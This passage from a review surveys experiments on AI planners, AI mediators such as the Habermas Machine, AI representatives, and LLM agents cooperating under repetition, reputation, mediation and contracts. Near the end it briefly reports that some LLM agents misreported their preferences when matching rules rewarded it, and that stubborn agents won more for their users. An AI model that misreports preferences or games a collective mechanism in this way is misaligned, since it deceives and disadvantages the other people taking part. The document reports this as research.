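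They started with records of about 4,800 ten-round games and trained neural networks to predict how many coins a player would contribute next. These clones also needed a way to vote. In pilot games, people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to their endowment, the coins they got each round. The researchers therefore set a clone's chance of voting for rule A over rule B to

1/(1 + e^(−1.4*d*)),

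where *d* is how much more the clone received from the fund under A over the whole game, divided by its endowment. For example, a clone with 4 coins a round that receives 4 more coins under A has a *d* of 1 and votes for A about 80% of the time. A clone with 10 coins a round would need 10 more coins to be equally likely to do so.

The planner was another neural network, which took in each player's endowment and contribution and set the four shares of the fund. Koster and colleagues trained it over about ten million simulated games to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. They chose that opponent because it had won a simulated tournament among the three standard rules and many mixtures of them. They then tested the planner on new people, added those people's choices to the data, retrained the clones and the planner, and repeated the cycle.

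The planner learned to pay players roughly in proportion to the share of their endowment that they gave, as the liberal egalitarian rule does. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half, so a rich player could no longer keep most of their coins and still collect a modest payout.

### How people voted

In the main experiments, each group played ten rounds with equal division and then ten rounds under each of two "referees", the AI rule and a rival rule. Each player then voted for the referee they wanted in a final paid game. A referee's chance of running that game equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the referee they liked less.

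The AI rule beat all three standard rules overall. A preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), also breaks down the votes by how many coins the three other players had. The last column of the table covers a fourth rival, which the researchers trained on simulated players who cared only about their own return.

| Coins of the other three players | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the rule trained on rational players |
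|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| **All games, as published** | **66.2%** | **60.8%** | **54.5%** | **57.2%** |

The AI rule's published vote share against the liberal egalitarian rule may be slightly too high. Koster and colleagues report 951 votes out of 1,744 (54.5%), but the preprint's counts for the five levels of wealth add up to 951 out of 1,768 (53.8%). The lead is small in both cases, and it comes mostly from groups with equal or moderately unequal wealth. In the two most unequal conditions combined, the AI rule got 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from an even split.

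When wealth was unequal, the rule trained on rational players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and even the poorer players ended up worse off. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two AI rules did about equally well. Koster and colleagues conclude that data from real people may be crucial for designing such rules, at least when wealth is unequal.

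The researchers also tested the AI rule against human referees. They recruited 61 people who had played before, trained them for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players then voted in groups where the three poorer members had 4 coins each. They preferred the AI rule, which won 62.4% of the votes according to the published paper and 63.3% according to the preprint. The human referees responded less to contributions than the AI rule did. They seldom gave the rich player a very low payout, and they gave poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had.

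The humans were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had three full practice games, while the planner had millions, and they had to set the shares by hand in every round. The liberal egalitarian rule is a better test of what human thought can produce, since it comes from political philosophy. In a vote between that rule and the AI rule, with the same distribution of wealth, the AI rule got only 52% of the votes.

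Democratic AI also required the researchers to find a strong rival to train against. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) did not need one in *HCMD-zero*. They began with a random rule, had each group play two games under it, and asked the players which game they preferred. Because the rule was the same both times, the games differed only in how people played, and the votes reflected which outcomes they liked. They trained clones on these choices and improved the planner by having it compete against a copy of itself for the clones' votes. New groups then played under the improved rule.

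After seven cycles, the planner had produced much the same rule as Democratic AI, using about a quarter as many games. The rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p < 0.06).

HCMD-zero also partly addresses the worry that clones predict behaviour badly under new rules. Clones trained on the early rounds of data got worse at predicting what people did under later rules, but each cycle supplied fresh data to correct them. The method requires people to live under unfinished rules. Balaguer and colleagues accept that it is usable only where this is safe, and suggest that designers might rule out harmful policies in advance.

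### A shared pool that can run dry

Each round of the public goods game starts afresh, but in fisheries and forests, what people take this year affects what is left for the next. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies a common pool that players can exhaust.

The pool starts at 200 units, which is also its maximum. In each round, the planner hands out units to four players, who choose how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%. If everyone keeps about 29% of what they receive, the pool stays the same size. With a full pool and equal shares of 50, each player could keep about 14 units a round, or nearly 2,300 for the group over 40 rounds. If everyone kept half, the pool would shrink by 30% a round and the group would collect only about 333 units before the pool was empty.

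Earlier laboratory studies had found that people contribute more to a common good when they can talk, punish free riders or vote to exclude them. Koster and colleagues left all of this out, so the outcome depended on how the planner handed out the units. Their three baseline rules gave each player

*w* · *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) · *R* · *s*,

where *R* is the size of the pool and *s* is the player's share of all the units returned in the previous round. The rule gives equal shares if *w* is 1 and shares proportional to past returns if *w* is 0. The third baseline was a mixture with a *w* of 0.5.

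The researchers trained clones on 537 earlier games and then trained a planner to maximise the total that the clones kept. Unlike the Democratic AI planner, this one had a memory of the game so far. In the first experiment, 640 people in 160 groups played for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of the four rules. (Across the whole project, 4,952 people took part.)

Equal shares encouraged free riding, and only 5% of those games lasted to the end. Under the mixed rule, 30% did. Under the proportional rule, 60% did, but never with all four players still active. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so had nothing to return and was permanently shut out. Under the AI planner, 65% of games lasted to the end, and in more than half of those all four players were still active.

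Players earned about 150% more under the AI planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the baselines. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. Inequality was even lower under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because nobody earned much.

The planner shared units fairly equally when the pool was nearly full and favoured dependable players when the pool was low. It often cut off players who returned little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Koster and colleagues compare this to forgiving versions of tit for tat.

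They then asked whether a simple formula could do the same job. They kept the baseline formula but let *w* rise with the size of the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)^22.

An exponent of 22 did best in simulations with clones. It makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The planner divides less than 1% of the pool equally at 150 units, about 10% at 180, about a third at 190, and all of it at 200.

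To see how this deters free riders, suppose one player keeps all 50 units in the first round while the other three keep 29% of theirs. The pool falls to 150. In the next round the free rider gets less than a tenth of a unit, while the others still get about 50 each and can keep 14 a round. The free rider would have kept more than 50 units by cooperating for four rounds. But if the others return a little more than they have to, the pool recovers. Once it reaches 190, the free rider gets about 15 units and can start contributing again, which the proportional rule would never allow.

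In a second experiment, with 40 groups under each rule, the formula produced about the same earnings as the AI planner, with less inequality. The researchers then retrained the planner on all the data so far and ran a third experiment with 80 groups under each rule. The new planner produced somewhat higher total earnings than the formula, but again with more inequality.

Players clearly preferred the formula to the AI planner. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were keener to play under it again. This may be partly because of what the researchers told them. Players under the formula read a short explanation of how it responded to the size of the pool, while players under the AI planner read only that it aimed to let everyone make as much money as possible. The experiment can't show how people would have rated the rules if they had understood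 both equally well.

### Changing who plays with whom

A planner can also change who interacts with whom without changing the payoffs. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed 16 people in a network where each was linked to about four or five others. In each of 30 rounds, a player who cooperated paid 5 cents for each neighbour, and every neighbour received 10 cents. A player with five neighbours paid 25 cents to cooperate, so they made money in that round only if at least three of those neighbours also cooperated.

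The researchers added bots, simple programs that offered people chances to make or break links, which people could decline. The bots followed fixed instructions and didn't learn. Their effect depended heavily on which links they suggested. The table shows the results for eight groups under each condition.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
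| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random changes | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting links to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

New links to cooperators did harm because they let defectors connect to people they could exploit. Cutting links to defectors let cooperators form clusters, where they gradually earned more than defectors. Bots that made no offers and simply always cooperated or played tit for tat didn't stop cooperation from declining. Shirado and Christakis also found that a single bot could raise cooperation by adapting its offers, first helping people drop defectors, then introducing them to more cooperators once all their neighbours were cooperating.

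McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used a similar game with 15 rounds and trained a neural network to recommend the links between players. About 70% of players cooperated at the start. By the last round, cooperation had risen to 77.7% with the neural network's recommendations. It had fallen to 42.8% when the links never changed, 57.0% with random recommendations, and 61.2% under a hand-written rule that separated defectors from cooperators.

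The trained planner was gentler with defectors than that rule was. It almost always recommended links between cooperators and advised defectors to break links with one another. It also suggested many links between defectors and cooperators early in the game, and fewer as the game went on. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. On average, defectors never earned less than cooperators, so lower earnings from defecting can't explain why so many people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform played a part.

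The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether introducing defectors to cooperators helps cooperation. This may be because Shirado and Christakis's harmful bots only made such introductions, while the trained planner also broke up groups of defectors and protected cooperators more over time. Isolating defectors also had different effects, raising cooperation in one study and only slowing its decline in the other. Because the results differ this much between similar games, they are a poor guide to what would happen on a real social network.

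McKee and colleagues also replaced their neural network with a simple rule that depends only on the round and on whether the two players cooperated last time. For example, it recommends cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In a follow-up with 224 people, the rule worked about as well as the network. Cooperation still declined under two other simple planners, which added links without favouring cooperators.

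### Small stakes, hidden wealth and practised players

All these games were short, and little money was at stake. Players in Democratic AI earned at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and those in McKee and colleagues' study earned about $12. Nearly all the DeepMind researchers' evidence on how people respond to their allocation rules comes from online volunteers in Britain and the United States. A computer also chose the rich players at random, and people may object more to a planner that redistributes their wages than to one that redistributes money they received by chance.

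Democratic AI pays people according to the share of their wealth that they contribute, so the planner needs to be given how much each person has. Suppose again that three players have 4 coins each and contribute them all. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a rich player with 10 coins can end up with no more than 10. But if that player could hide 5 coins and contribute the other 5, the planner would treat them as having given everything. They would get 6.8 coins from the fund and end up with 11.8. The AI rule would also reward hiding coins. Economists design mechanisms largely to deal with private information of this kind, but in these experiments the planner already had the information.

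Players might also learn to exploit a rule by studying it. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind Democratic AI, concede that learned rules aren't guaranteed to withstand strategic players, and think it may well be possible to train a player to disrupt one badly. People might also change their behaviour to influence the next version of a rule if they know that what they do will shape it. Rules designed on paper don't have this problem. The one-ballot lottery in Democratic AI removes the reason to vote dishonestly about the next game, but players still have a reason to mislead the planner while it is learning.

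Koster and colleagues tested whether their common-pool planner would become less effective as players gained practice. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. Some groups played under the retrained planner. The others played under the proportional rule, with instructions that explained how much everyone could keep without shrinking the pool. Earnings were higher under the planner in all three games, and from the first game to the third they rose under the planner and fell under the proportional rule.

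This is good evidence that people didn't stumble on a loophole within about 80 rounds. It is weaker evidence that people wouldn't find one if they had months to look or software to help them. The planner tends to readmit defectors with a generous offer, which is an obvious place to look for a loophole.

### Votes as a goal

Democratic AI trains a planner to win votes, which spares researchers from having to define fairness. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that such a planner could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They think this matters less in their game, where the minority is the rich player, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's goal, much as constitutions do.

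The rule trained on rational players shows how much the rich player's protection depended on bargaining power. It favoured the three poorer players, and it lost votes because the rich player could respond by withholding the largest contribution. A minority with nothing to withhold would lack this defence, so a planner trained on votes could take from that minority and lose only the minority's votes.

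Votes also don't measure how much each person cares. A rule that slightly benefits three players and ruins the fourth would win by three votes to one. In the survey after the vote, the best predictor of a player's choice was which referee they expected to personally do better under. The votes therefore mostly measured self-interest, though views about fairness and cooperation also predicted them.

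The researchers still decided how wealth was distributed, which rules the planner competed against, and that each player's vote counted equally. Koster and colleagues regard this as a strength, because people keep control by choosing the alternatives. Tacchetti and colleagues add that voting on outcomes captures only part of democracy, leaving out deliberation, institutions and political leadership.

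### Rules that people can understand

A government that adopted a learned rule would have to explain it to the people living under it. Koster and colleagues prepared for this by giving the Democratic AI planner no memory. Its payouts depend only on the current round, so the researchers could draw the whole rule as a chart of payouts against the contributions of the rich player and the others. Players rated the Democratic AI rule more transparent and predictable than the rule trained on rational players. They also rated it above equal division, even though equal division is simpler, which suggests that these ratings partly reflect how much people liked the results.

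Leaving out memory isn't always possible. The common-pool planner had memory, and its behaviour was hard to explain even after close study. Replacing it with a formula reduced total earnings little or not at all, and McKee and colleagues' simple rule caused no measurable loss of cooperation. In both cases the neural network was most useful for discovering a rule that people could then write down, criticise and change. These were small games, though, and a neural network that designs a tax system might have no such simple substitute.

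People may also care whether a human or an AI wrote the rule. The Democratic AI players didn't know that one of their referees was an AI system, and Koster and colleagues accept that some might have preferred a human for that reason alone if they had known. Shirado and Christakis told one set of groups which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, and the bots still raised cooperation. But those bots only made suggestions that people could refuse.

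Koster and colleagues say that their results don't support "AI government". They want AI systems to propose policies and elected people to decide whether to adopt them. Tacchetti and colleagues likewise describe the research as a proof of concept that isn't ready for use in areas such as redistribution or public health. McKee and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps be able to opt out of dealing with an AI planner. That would be easy to arrange for a system that recommends contacts, but much harder for one that sets taxes or fishing quotas, because people who opted out could still benefit from everyone else's restraint.

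## AI mediation of disagreement, tested on people

The planners in the last section divided coins or recommended contacts, so the possible outcomes were known in advance. When a group has to agree on a law, a treaty or a policy, the possible outcomes aren't all known. There may be a proposal that nearly everyone could accept, but each person knows only what they would accept, and perhaps nobody has thought of the proposal yet. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give the example of kidney transplants in the United States. In the early 2000s, people objected that the rule for allocating kidneys was unfair to the elderly and ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula with ten variables won wide praise from doctors and patients, but the process took 20 years.

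A vote can select such a proposal only if somebody has already put it on the ballot. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. An arrangement in between might have had more support, but nobody could vote for it. Language models can write new options. They can also use what people say in their own words to predict how much each person would like a new option, which matters because people can't read and rate hundreds of drafts.

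### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind comes from Google DeepMind, where Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a mediator called the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The participants, usually five to a group, never talk to one another. The system works like a human mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept:

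1. Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several statements, and the participants rank those themselves.
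5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the statement that the group ranked highest.
6. The system writes and selects revised statements in the same way, using the critiques. Participants rank these too, then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and so prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three people like compromise A and two like compromise B, but the model has written three slightly different versions of A and each supporter has a different favourite. B then gets two first choices and each version of A gets one. But every version of A beats B by three votes to two, so one of them wins. Like any rule that isn't a dictatorship, the Schulze method breaks one of Arrow's conditions, because the group's ranking of two statements can depend on the other statements.

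The researchers trained the system on data from 2,473 people. Tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated vote contributed most to people's approval of the statements. The system also seemed to do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model given instructions but no special training, though both models are now old.

### How the groups responded

In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters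 found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The machine's lead over amateur mediators was modest, and the comparison left out the critique stage. Its speed may matter more in practice, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

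The critiques helped. In three further experiments with 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred the revision only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some second-round statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

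To measure agreement, the researchers subtracted the percentage of a group on the minority side of a question from the percentage on the majority side. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth discussion. Scores did not change when 372 other people only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views can't explain the effect. But views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the effect comes from mediation in general.

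Mediation of this kind could just help the majority get its way. An analysis of the texts found that the weight of minority opinions rose from 29% in the original statements to 36% in the revised ones. The minority's average share of the group was also 29%. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Agreement within groups rose as before, and on five questions separate groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

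A biased AI mediator could also push many more groups the same way than a biased human could, because one system might mediate for thousands of groups. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the side the machine's statements leaned towards and the side people moved to, though a test of this size could have missed a weak link.

### Later tests and criticisms

Experiments have found less clear benefits from language models that join a live group chat. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money among charities. An AI facilitator did not significantly increase consensus, although participants strongly preferred having one. The groups may have had little room to improve, since their median consensus score was already about 91 after the first discussion. The facilitator also tended to repeat outlying proposals and restate them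 formally, which kept them under discussion. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied three-person groups that had to pool information to find the best candidate. A model that addressed the whole group brought out the most information about that candidate. But this task has a correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about how well such a model would help with disputes over values.

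Critics of the Habermas Machine have focused on what people's approval of its statements means. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that participants may trust the machine because they mistakenly think it is objective, even though its designers chose its voting rule and training. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they may not have understood those choices. According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a statement's popularity may show only that a language model is good at finding a framing that appeals to people with different initial views. If so, two people could endorse the same sentence and mean different things by it.

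Others question whether consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by arguing that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

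### Several statements instead of one

A single statement that everyone can accept on a subject like abortion is likely to be vague. Fish and colleagues instead produce a slate, a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the people. They call their approach generative social choice, after social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

The procedure queries a language model in two ways. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement. In a generative query, it writes a new statement that suits part of a group as well as possible. To choose a slate of five statements for 100 people, the procedure first generates the statement that a group of 20 would rate highest, with each possible group judged by its least satisfied member. It adds that statement to the slate, assigns those 20 people to it, and repeats the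 process with the remaining 80.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. In general, if *n* people share *k* statements, each statement represents *n*/*k* people. The condition rules out any case in which

- at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some statement at level *θ* or higher, and
- all of them rate the statement they were assigned below *θ*.

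Suppose 20 opponents of abortion would all rate some statement 5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 6. When the procedure first assigns any of them to a statement, all 20 are still available, so there is a statement that 20 available people would rate 5 or higher. The procedure picks the best statement for 20 people, so everyone it assigns in that round, including at least one of the 20 opponents, rates their statement at least 5. The 20 therefore can't all be badly represented. This reasoning covers every statement anyone could write, not only those somebody proposed.

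The guarantee fails if the model makes mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that these opponents would welcome a moderate statement, the procedure assigns them to that statement and never looks for the one they wanted. The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves a guarantee that weakens gradually as the errors grow. With moderate errors, for example, it might rule out only cases in which 30 people, rather than 20, are all more than one rating level worse off than they could have been. This version also limits the total length of the slate. If nine people in ten hold one view, statements of that view make up nine-tenths of its words.

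Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions on 100 Americans who had written about abortion policy and rated five example statements. The predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two actual ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. The researchers then produced a slate of five statements from these people's answers and showed it to 100 new people. They matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

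| | Generative social choice | GPT-4o asked directly for five statements |
|---|---|---|
| People "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| People less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group that a statement from the other slate would have served better | 5 | 9 |

Violating the condition would have taken a group of 20, so neither slate failed this check. The elaborate procedure was only slightly better than a single request to the same model. Its main advantage is a provable guarantee of representation. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called it the only method so far with such a guarantee. The Habermas Machine also uses a formal voting rule, but nothing limits how far its predicted rankings can differ from what people want.

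For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the model. Participants would vote on the slate and on statements written by other participants, and the group would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation. The group would then have a fair description of its disagreement, but it would still have to decide what the law on abortion should be. In the trial, three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but would allow it in cases of special hardship.

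### AI representatives

Both methods need people to write down their views on each question, which limits how many questions they can address. Researchers have therefore begun to test AI agents that deliberate on behalf of absent people. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) opened a public website where an agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and then joins discussions on its own. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The Schulze method then uses these rankings to pick the winning statement.

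The agents' opinions were similar enough to raise doubts about whether they reflected the users' views. Average similarity (where 1 means identical) was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents that had more information about their users did not write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that the opinions came partly from the models. But the comparison included only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and opinions can also be similar because people agree.

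Users could correct anything their agent had written, and the site emailed them something to review every week, but only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory did not change its earlier contributions, so the most active agents would leave the most mistakes on the site.

Low and colleagues also found a trade-off between statements that represent everyone and statements specific enough to act on. Of the ten methods they tried, asking a model to be specific produced the most practical statement but reduced support. The size of the reduction is unclear because the support was estimated by two AI judges, whose estimates differed widely. One estimated that participants would prefer the specific statement to a plain summary 26% of the time, and the other estimated 87%.

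In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked people what they thought of being represented. 746 Americans each helped divide three AI safety budgets among four priorities, using a different process for each budget.

| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
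| AI representative | Gave an interview to an agent, which then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one model, which set the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants rated discussion through an agent about as fair as direct discussion and generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. But some felt they had no control, and one wrote that their agent had been "steamrolled". No other humans took part in the discussions, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept a result that other people's agents had negotiated. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, participants were evenly split over whether they would prefer that or an agent.

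A person can also feel well represented by an AI that does not act as they would have. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports that when groups of language models with assigned personas deliberated, their reasons and preferences did not come into line as people's can. Predicting the views of a whole population may be easier than predicting one person's, because errors about individuals can cancel out. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that when fewer than 30% of people had been sampled, adding a model's predictions estimated collective preferences more accurately than using the sample alone. It also warns that a system built to represent citizens could be used to monitor or control them.

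### Steering the result

The Habermas Machine relies on participants being honest, whereas economists design mechanisms on the assumption that people will lie if they benefit from it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that researchers still need to work out what a strategic participant would do and how to detect it. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), which simulates a similar kind of mediator, also leaves misreporting to future work.

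How much people can change the result by lying depends on how the system combines their opinions. Suppose five people are choosing a speed limit and want 20, 25, 30, 30 and 40. The average is 29, and the person who wants 40 can raise it to 39 by asking for 90. The median, or middle value, stays at 30 if that person asks for any number above 30. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that for more complex problems, no rule can prevent manipulation and also meet a few basic conditions, such as treating all participants alike.

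The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so participants can't gain weight just by claiming to feel more strongly, but they can still try to change which statements it writes and how it predicts their rankings. Its revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, so a participant might gain by objecting to a statement they could have accepted. None of the experiments tested this. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* found that the way participants write can skew the consensus statements that language models write, and that the defence it tried was only partly effective.

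AI representatives create more ways to gain influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that simulated people gave their agents, then compared each person's preferred budget with the final one. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them honestly. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least, so people who could choose a better model might get more of what they wanted.

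In the experiment with people, participants whose agents were less cooperative were keener to have an agent represent them. If everyone responded by making their own agent more stubborn, the agents could end up in a social dilemma themselves. Agents may also misreport preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that some did so when the rules for matching participants rewarded it.

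### Agreement on words and conflicts of interest

Anthis and colleagues first asked their simulated participants to draft a policy on groups of AI agents that work together. In all 1,000 discussions, the participants agreed at the earliest possible moment. The researchers switched to budgets because every percentage point given to one priority has to come from another. Real people would probably have argued longer over the policy's wording, but they too can avoid a conflict by choosing wording that leaves it unresolved.

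The experiments with the Habermas Machine have a similar limitation. Participants had no money or power at stake, and nobody had to act on the statements. The researchers measured opinions just before and after the sessions, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted for months or affected how anyone voted. In 60% of discussions, participants said their view hadn't changed at all.

Even sincere and lasting agreement may not change behaviour. Two towns that share a fishery could both endorse "we should all fish less" and still be in a social dilemma, although a mediator might help them find a quota that both would sign. If their situation were a stag hunt instead, the statement could be enough to change their behaviour, provided both believed it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe common ground as a step before negotiation or a decision. They suggest that states might use an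 AI mediator for the first phase of talks and leave the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods.

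## How AI agents behave in social dilemmas under different rules

If two towns let AI agents make their fishing decisions, the agents face the same social dilemma the towns did. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each make cooperation an equilibrium. They also tested how well large language models cooperate under each of the four.

### Four mechanisms side by side

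The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning (counted as two). They told each model to maximise its own total points and stated all the payoffs, but labelled the actions "A0", "A1" and so on and didn't name the games. Every model played itself and every other model, with three runs of each combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

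The first two games were the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. In the third, a public goods game, three players each decide whether to put one point into a fund, which grows by half before they share it equally. In the fourth, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but a player who expects the other to name 5 can get 6 by naming 4. A player who expects 4 does best to name 3, and the same reasoning leads both players down to 2.

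Under repetition, the agents knew that after each round there was an 80% chance of playing another with the same players, and they saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. One version showed agents their new partner's recent games, and a fuller version also showed the recent games of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation and contracts, the agents designed the rules themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract and voted for every proposal it approved of. The agents then played under the winning proposal, but they could still decline to use it.

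The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, from 0% if everyone defected to 100% if everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
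| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The models were told to care only about their own points in a game played once, so defecting was the correct choice. This means people who give their agents such instructions can't count on them to cooperate on their own.

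### Selection for higher payoffs

Owners will probably switch to whichever agents earn them the most. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with a population divided equally among the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, they calculated each model's average earnings against the current population, multiplied its share by e^(0.1 × that average), and rescaled the shares to add up to one. If one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5% per step. If the two started with equal shares and that lead lasted 50 steps, the first model's share would be about 148 times the second's.

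In the unmodified games, selection reduced the gain from 7% to 2% because it drove out the models that sometimes cooperated. Under the mechanisms, selection raised the gain to 99% with repetition and to almost exactly 100% with mediation and contracts, because it reduced the share of models that used the rules badly. Under mediation in the original population, for example, Claude and the two Gemini versions each got about 86% of the gain, while GPT-4o got 24%. The simulation didn't cover reputation, where partners keep changing and so no pair of models has its own payoff.

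This process changes how common each model is, based on payoffs from three runs of each pairing, but the models themselves don't learn. A result near 100% means that the most successful of these six models cooperate well with one another. Somebody could still build an agent to exploit them, a possibility the researchers leave to future work.

### Why some mechanisms worked better than others

The theorem shows that each mechanism has a cooperative equilibrium, but not how hard that equilibrium is to find. It is easiest for agents to find with a contract. Once they have accepted a good one, each does best by cooperating, whatever the others do, so no agent has to predict the others' behaviour. One well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. Cooperation was the best choice regardless of what others did under 94% of the proposed contracts in the public goods game and 81% in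 the prisoner's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. But GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when such a mediator had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best for it, then chose partly at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

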